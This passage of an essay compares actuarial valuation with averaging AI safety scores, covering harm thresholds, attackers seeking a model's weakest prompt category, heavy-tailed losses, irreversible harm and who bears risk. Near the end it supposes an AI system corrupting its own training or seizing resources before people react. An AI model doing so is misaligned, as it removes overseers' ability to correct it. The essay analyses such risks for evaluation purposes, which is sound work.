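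The growth of separate policies fits that account, but it does not show that insurers have solved the problem of correlated losses, because a company can sell a few hundred policies with modest limits and survive even if every customer claims at once. The terms of larger portfolios would be better evidence. If insurers charged less when their customers used different model providers, or capped total payments for a fault at any one provider, the size of the discount or cap would indicate how much dependence between claims they expect.

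## Where harm does not behave like an insurance payment

An insurer can limit by contract what it pays for an AI failure, but the contract does not limit the harm. One objection to comparing insurance valuation with the averaging of safety scores is that insurance payments change smoothly with the size of a loss, while harm to people may begin suddenly, so a rule about averages that holds for payments may not hold for harm.

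But insurance payments are not smooth either. The payment from a reinsurance layer has a corner at the attachment point and another at the limit, and if the layer is narrow, the payment jumps almost at once from nothing to the full amount. Actuaries can still calculate its expected value because they have three things that are often all missing for harm from AI: a contract that fixes the payment for every size of loss, losses and payments that are both amounts of money, and past losses that show roughly how likely each size is.

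In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) gives an example of how a vague word can hide differences in payoff. In 2007, Morgan Stanley wanted to protect itself against a "collapse" in property prices, which could mean a fall of any size, and took positions that would gain from a mild fall but lose heavily from a severe one. The bank correctly forecast a fall, but it also needed to work out the payment at each price. Financial contracts have term sheets that list what each side pays in every case, but no such document specifies how much harm a user suffers from a third piece of bad medical advice.

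### Harm that starts at a threshold

Suppose a user comes to harm only if the model fails in at least 10% of that user's conversations. The harm function is then a step: 0 below a failure rate of 10%, and 1 from there on. (The earlier threshold of three failures applied to a count, and chance rounded it into a curve. This one applies to the rate itself.)

A step function is neither convex nor concave. At a failure rate of 10%, the step is at 1, above the chord from 0 to 20%, which is at one half there, so the step is not convex. At 5%, the step is at 0, below the chord from 0 to 10%, which is also at one half, so it is not concave. Jensen's inequality therefore does not give the direction of the error.

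The mean still sets a limit. Let m be the mean failure rate, t the threshold, and q the share of users at or above it. Replace the rate of each of these users with t, and every other user's rate with 0. No rate has gone up, so the new mean, q × t, is at most m. This gives *Markov's inequality*:

q ≤ m/t.

With a mean failure rate of 1% and a harm threshold of 10%, the share of users harmed can be anywhere from zero to 10%. It is zero if every user has a failure rate of 1%, and 10% in the two-group example. The plug-in value is zero in both cases.

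If the mean is above the threshold, the plug-in value jumps to 100%, but the true share q can be small. Users below the threshold have rates under t, and no rate exceeds 1, so if any users are below the threshold, q only has to exceed (m − t)/(1 − t). With a threshold of 10% and a mean of 11%, that is 1.1%. A model with a mean failure rate of 9% could therefore harm 90% of its users, while one with a mean of 11% could harm little more than 1%.

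A published standard deviation, σ, would narrow the range. If the mean is below the threshold, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality gives

q ≤ σ²/(σ² + (t − m)²).

With a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, at most 1.2% of users are at or above 10%. In the two-group example, the standard deviation is three points, so the limit on that share is again 10%.

When harm begins only past a threshold, the actuarial warning against relying on the mean is stronger, because systems with the same mean score can cause very different amounts of harm. The warning is also harder to act on, because an evaluator has to guess where harm begins, whereas a reinsurer can read the attachment point in the contract.

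### Thresholds that differ between people

People come to harm at different failure rates. The share harmed at a failure rate p is the share whose threshold is p or lower. With many different thresholds, the single step becomes a gradual curve whose shape depends on how the thresholds are distributed.

Toxicologists have long argued about this curve because they need to estimate the effects of doses too small to test. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* (White, Cote and colleagues, 2008) describes a meeting of 17 experts organised by the US Environmental Protection Agency and Johns Hopkins University. Almost all preferred to draw a straight line from the lowest observed responses down to zero dose, unless evidence about a particular chemical supported something else. They argued that differences between people, existing disease and background exposure smooth and straighten a population's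 response, even if each person has a threshold. A few had reservations because the body can repair some damage.

Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, reply that variation widens the curve without straightening it. Factors that affect sensitivity tend to multiply. If one person takes up three times as much of a chemical as another, and differences in metabolism contribute a factor of five, the total difference is fifteenfold. Many independent factors like these produce a lognormal distribution of thresholds, in which the logarithms of the thresholds follow a bell curve. The population's response is then S-shaped and starts out almost flat. If everyone has the same threshold, the population has that threshold too.

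This dispute matters for averages because if the relationship is a straight line, harm is additive and the mean is enough. The table applies four distributions of thresholds to the two-group example. In each, the median threshold is 10% (in the first, everyone's is exactly 10%), and thresholds are unrelated to users' failure rates.

| Users' thresholds | Share of users harmed | Plug-in value from the 1% mean |
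|---|---|---|
| All at 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Lognormal, two thirds between 5% and 20% | 5% | 0.04% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Lognormal, two thirds between 2% and 50% | 5% | 7.6% |

The plug-in value can be a hundred times too low, exactly right or too high, depending only on how much people's thresholds differ. This variation can therefore weaken the actuarial warning, but only if the spread is suitable.

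The curve can rise in a straight line from zero only if some people have thresholds practically at zero. Variation alone does not guarantee that such people exist, so Rhomberg and colleagues have the stronger mathematical argument. One of them worked for Dow Chemical, which has an interest in how regulators treat low doses. More recent work still favours the other side in practice. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* holds that a single cutoff underestimates harm because it ignores the most susceptible people. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* recommends assuming some risk at low exposures unless data show a threshold for the entire exposed population. This cautious assumption is reasonable for protecting people, but it does not estimate the curve.

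Measurement error can also make a threshold look like a straight line. Rhomberg and colleagues cite simulations in which everyone had the same threshold for air pollution, but researchers measured the pollution at a central station instead of where each person breathed. With realistic measurement errors, the response looked linear. A company could make the same mistake if it compared the failure rate for each user with later complaints, but estimated each rate from only ten conversations. It might see complaints rise steadily with the failure rate and conclude that the average was enough.

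### Attackers look for the weakest point

Unlike a storm, which hits houses regardless of how strong their roofs are, an attacker can search for weak points. In the two-group example, suppose the groups are kinds of prompt instead of kinds of user. An attacker who discovers the weak kind will use only that kind and so face the maximum failure rate of 10%, while other users still face the mean rate of 1%. If attackers like this account for 5% of all uses, the overall failure rate rises to 1.45%, and they cause about a third of the failures.

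The gap between the maximum and the mean may not close as models improve. In the experiment with hateful requests about 16 groups, Brito and colleagues found that protection varied more between groups in larger models.

Fixing the weakest point also helps less against an attacker than the drop in the average suggests. Suppose five kinds of prompt are equally common and have failure rates of 10%, 8%, 0, 0 and 0. If the developer fixes the first, the average falls from 3.6% to 1.6%, but an attacker switches to the second and still succeeds 8% of the time. If failures differ in severity, an attacker who wants to do damage will look for the kind of prompt with the highest product of failure rate and severity, which may be one that rarely works.

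Attackers can also learn before they choose. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine two attacks, each of which would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. Someone who looks only at these probabilities will expect the attacker to choose B, and will defend only against B.

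But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With a probability of 60% it would, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of deaths is

- 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000 if the defender protects only against B;
- 0.6 × 200,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 200,000 = 144,000 if the defender protects against both.

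The error has the same form as a plug-in value. An attacker who must choose at once has a 60% chance of success, which is the larger of the two averages. An attacker who can investigate B first has a 72% chance, because they can base their choice on what they find. The larger of two quantities is a convex function of them, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least the larger of their two averages.

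Brown and Cox were answering analysts who saw no fundamental difference between the probability of an attack and that of a natural disaster. Their example shows that the calculation has to include what the attacker might learn. It does not refute the use of expected values, since the better defence is still the one with fewer expected deaths. If the defender cannot know what the attacker might learn, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all plausible probabilities.

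They also point out that an attacker may read the defender's analysis. If the defender ranks five attacks by likelihood and prepares for the top two, the attacker can avoid those two, which makes the ranking wrong. Publishing a separate failure rate for every policy area has a similar drawback, because attackers can see where to start.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance can reduce only accidental harm, because nobody can buy cover for harm they do on purpose. Adversaries also make averages riskier to rely on. The usual remedy, weighting each group by its exposure, no longer works because adversaries shift exposure to wherever the failure rate is highest.

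### Losses without a stable average

Taleb, a former options trader, distinguishes a *binary forecast*, which concerns whether an event will happen, from a *payoff*, which is how much someone gains or loses. In one of Taleb's examples, a trader expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. This is consistent because a fall, though less likely, would be so much larger than a rise that the bet has a positive expected value.

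A safety score is a tally of binary outcomes, and harm is a payoff. To see how far apart they can be, let P(x) be the probability that a loss exceeds x, and let K be the size at which people would call it a disaster. It is tempting to estimate the expected loss from disasters as K × P(K). Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the full amount as

K × P(K) + the area under the curve P(x) from K upwards.

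The product K × P(K) treats every disaster as if it stopped exactly at K, and the area adds the excess. If losses follow a normal distribution and K is a level that they exceed once in 1,000 times, the area adds only about 9%. Many kinds of loss have much heavier tails, in which P(x) is proportional to x^(−α). The number α is the *tail index*, and a smaller one means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the area is K × P(K)/(α − 1), so the total is

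K × P(K) × α/(α − 1).

When 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, α is about 1.16, and the total is more than seven times K × P(K), however high K is.

Disasters can become rarer even as expected losses grow, and there are signs of this in AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of AI incidents, which roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, with an index of AI use, which grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over that period. Meanwhile, the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 a typical case was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 families were bringing wrongful death suits, and a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

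If the average harm per incident rose more than fivefold, expected harm per use went up despite the lower incident rate. The evidence is too weak to show whether it did. Trout and colleagues call their data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions, and a few lawsuits are weak evidence about the average incident. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which built the index, also has a commercial interest in insurance for AI. Trout and colleagues warn that rare, very large losses could come to dominate expected loss if developers and insurers do little to control them.

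### When the mean is infinite

If the tail index is 1 or less, the area under the curve is infinite, and so is the mean. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list studies that estimate tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents. Every real loss is finite, because the world has a finite amount of money, so the average of past losses is finite too. But with a tail this heavy, the average may never settle, because occasionally a new loss is large enough to change it substantially.

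Capping losses makes the mean finite, but its value then depends on the cap. For example, if losses start at $10,000 with a tail index of 0.65, and any loss above $10 million is counted as $10 million, the mean is about $300,000. With a cap of $10 billion, the mean is $3.6 million, and with a cap of $10 trillion, it is $40 million. Few incidents would come near the higher caps, so past data would hardly help to choose between them.

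An insurer avoids this problem by writing a limit into the policy. With a limit of $10 million and no deductible, its expected payment per loss is about $300,000 in all three cases. The limit makes the expected payment calculable, but someone else bears the loss above it. An evaluator measuring harm to society has to count that part too.

*Pooling* normally protects an insurer by making the average loss steadier, but even an insurer loses this protection if it sells cover without a limit. According to *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022), if independent losses follow a Pareto distribution (the standard heavy-tailed distribution) with an infinite mean, the average of several losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given high amount.

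Sometimes researchers can estimate a useful mean anyway. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average was 4.9 million deaths and the median was 76,000. The data look like a sample from a distribution with an infinite mean, but an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb transformed the numbers so that this maximum became infinity, fitted a heavy tail, and transformed the result back. The corrected mean is 7 million deaths, so the plain average is about 30% too low.

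The estimate is rough. The estimated tail-heaviness parameter is 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and values above 1 correspond to an infinite mean before the correction. The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, so the data do not exclude a value below 1. The death tolls of ancient plagues are also uncertain.

### Are failure rates still worth measuring?

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) argue in *False Dichotomy Alert* that probabilities are still useful when tails are heavy. Tetlock's research programme identifies and trains people who are unusually good at estimating the probability of political events. Taleb and two co-authors had criticised it for neglecting extreme losses. Tetlock and colleagues reply that it never aimed to estimate such losses, and that anyone who calls for precautions against a disaster relies on a rough probability, whether or not they admit it. Without one,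 they argue, anyone could block any technology by describing a worst case. They ask whether a prudent US president would have acted differently in 2019 if the estimated probability of a pandemic in 2020 had been 10% instead of 1%.

In reply, Taleb and colleagues doubt that raising the estimated probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in practice. They also show that small errors in a probability can become large errors in the size of the loss. With a tail index of 0.5, halving a probability quadruples the corresponding loss.

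The two examples are compatible. A tenfold change in an event's probability changes the expected loss tenfold, if the average loss per event is finite. But a change from 15% to 17% is negligible if the average loss is uncertain by a factor of ten. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods may improve forecasts less and less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows where the benefit ends.

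If a developer halves the failure rate on an AI safety test and the mix of severities stays the same, expected harm also halves, even if nobody can estimate the total harm. Expected harm falls by less if the developer removes mainly minor failures. An estimate of harm can be very imprecise even when the failure rate is very precise, because counting failures more accurately doesn't measure how bad the worst ones are.

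The list of possible failures may be incomplete. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss is the sum of losses from a random number of events, each drawn from a known distribution. To use it, an analyst has to know what kinds of event can happen. They argue that some harms from advanced AI have never occurred and nobody has imagined them, so a calculation based only on past events gives them a probability of zero. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reaches a less extreme conclusion about one event, the failure of a model that many companies share. An analyst can partly assess its probability from the incident histories that providers publish, but there are few past cases, and the maximum loss grows with the number of customers.

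Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate each scenario's probability and cost. The US government already requires insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The method may also reduce exaggerated fears, because writing out every step can show that a scenario is implausible. However, it cannot show how many scenarios the team has missed.

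Heavy tails therefore strengthen the warning about averages, but they also make the actuary's alternative harder to apply. Calculating harm for every possible outcome before averaging requires a distribution of outcomes, and nobody has a reliable one for the largest AI losses.

### Harm that nobody can undo

An insurance payment can replace a car or a warehouse, but not a life. Some failures also prevent everything that would have come after them. Taleb accounts for this by adding a survival condition to the formula for a trader's total profit. Once the running total falls below a fixed level, the trader is bankrupt and later gains no longer count.

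Suppose an AI system provides one unit of benefit a year for 100 years and fails with a probability of 1% each year. If a failure costs only that year's benefit, the expected loss is one unit out of 100. If the first failure ends all later benefits as well, the expected total is

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 62.8,

so the expected loss is about 37 units. Both systems have the same failure rate, and a score that reports only the rate cannot distinguish between them.

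A mean failure rate can also be too pessimistic when failures are irreversible, because it overstates the chance of at least one failure, which is the chance that matters. If the yearly rate is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the chance of a failure within 100 years is 43%, but using the mean rate of 1% gives 63%. Treating an irreversible failure like an ordinary one understates its severity, but the two errors may not cancel out.

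### Who bears the harm

Suppose a company can release one of two models. Model A fails 10% of the time for a tenth of its users and never for the rest. Model B fails 1.2% of the time for everyone. If all failures are equally harmful and all users equally active, model A does less expected harm, because its mean failure rate is 1%.

Members of an insurance pool agree to join, pay a premium, and receive money if they suffer a loss. Model A's at-risk users may not know they are at risk, and they receive nothing when the model fails them. Other people benefit from its lower total harm. Adding up harm across people treats a loss to one person as balanced by a gain to another, although nobody experiences both. Moral philosophers call this problem the *separateness of persons*.

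In the strongest version of the objection, the total for model A is correct, including the severity of every failure, but a correct total does not determine which model the company may release. An at-risk user of model A can complain of a 10% failure rate that the company could have reduced to 1.2%. Under model B, nobody has a complaint of that size. Better data or a better way of averaging would not answer the at-risk user's complaint, because the calculation contains no mistake.

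A defender of expected value can reply that model B causes a fifth more failures, and that the additional victims are separate persons too. People who did not know which group they would belong to would choose model A because it gives them a lower chance of failure. If it is worse for risk to fall heavily on a few, the harm function can include that. For example, an evaluator might square each user's failure rate before averaging. The average harm is then 0.001 for model A and 0.000144 for model B, so B is clearly better. Even an exponent of 1.1 puts B slightly ahead.

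This reply shows that a concern for distribution is compatible with calculating expected values. It is weaker where the company already knows who is at risk, because those users have no reason to accept a choice made as if nobody knew. It also doesn't settle how much extra weight a concentrated risk should have. An insurance contract would specify that weight, but here it is a moral judgement on which people may reasonably disagree.

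Both sides need the separate failure rates. The objection therefore extends the actuarial warning to a case where Jensen's inequality raises no problem. When harm is proportional to failures, the mean gives exactly the right total but does not show who suffers.

### The case for relying on average performance

The best argument for judging an AI system by its average behaviour comes from research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The argument depends on the stakes being low, meaning that a few decisions matter little on their own. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain it.

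Under this assumption, a developer does not have to foresee every difficult case. If users start asking new kinds of question, the system may answer badly for a while. The developer then trains it on those questions, and the harm in the meantime is small because each bad answer does little damage. Similarly, an insurer with many small claims can raise its prices after a bad year.

The mathematics compares the system with an ideal one that always acts as intended. Let ρ be the largest difference that a single decision can make, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total shortfall below a constant multiple of

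ρ × k × √T.

The total still grows, but more slowly than the number of decisions, T, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Suppose a decision can cost at most $1 and retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions. Leaving out the constant, the limit is $10 million after 100 million decisions, or 10 cents per decision. After 10 billion decisions, it is one cent per decision. But if a single decision can cost $1 million, the limit after 10 billion decisions is $10,000 per decision, which is too high to be reassuring.

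The argument holds only under several conditions. The developer must be able to recognise bad decisions, or retraining will not correct them. Retraining must also work, which is mathematically guaranteed only for a simple class of problems, those with a convex training objective. For neural networks, the claim that it works rests on experience and informal reasoning. The AI system must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize resources before people can react. Even if all these conditions hold, a situation could deteriorate in thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

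The assumption began as a way to isolate one part of the alignment problem, and its proponents did not expect it to hold in general. It is plausible for a system that suggests film titles or corrects spelling, and for such systems it considerably weakens the actuarial warning. It is much less plausible for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Trout and colleagues describe how Anthropic at first restricted access to the model so that defenders had time to repair the flaws.

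A product can also be low-stakes for the company but high-stakes for a user. Retraining can steadily improve a chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in a million conversations, and the company's average will improve with it, but later versions do not help the person who has already followed the dangerous answer.
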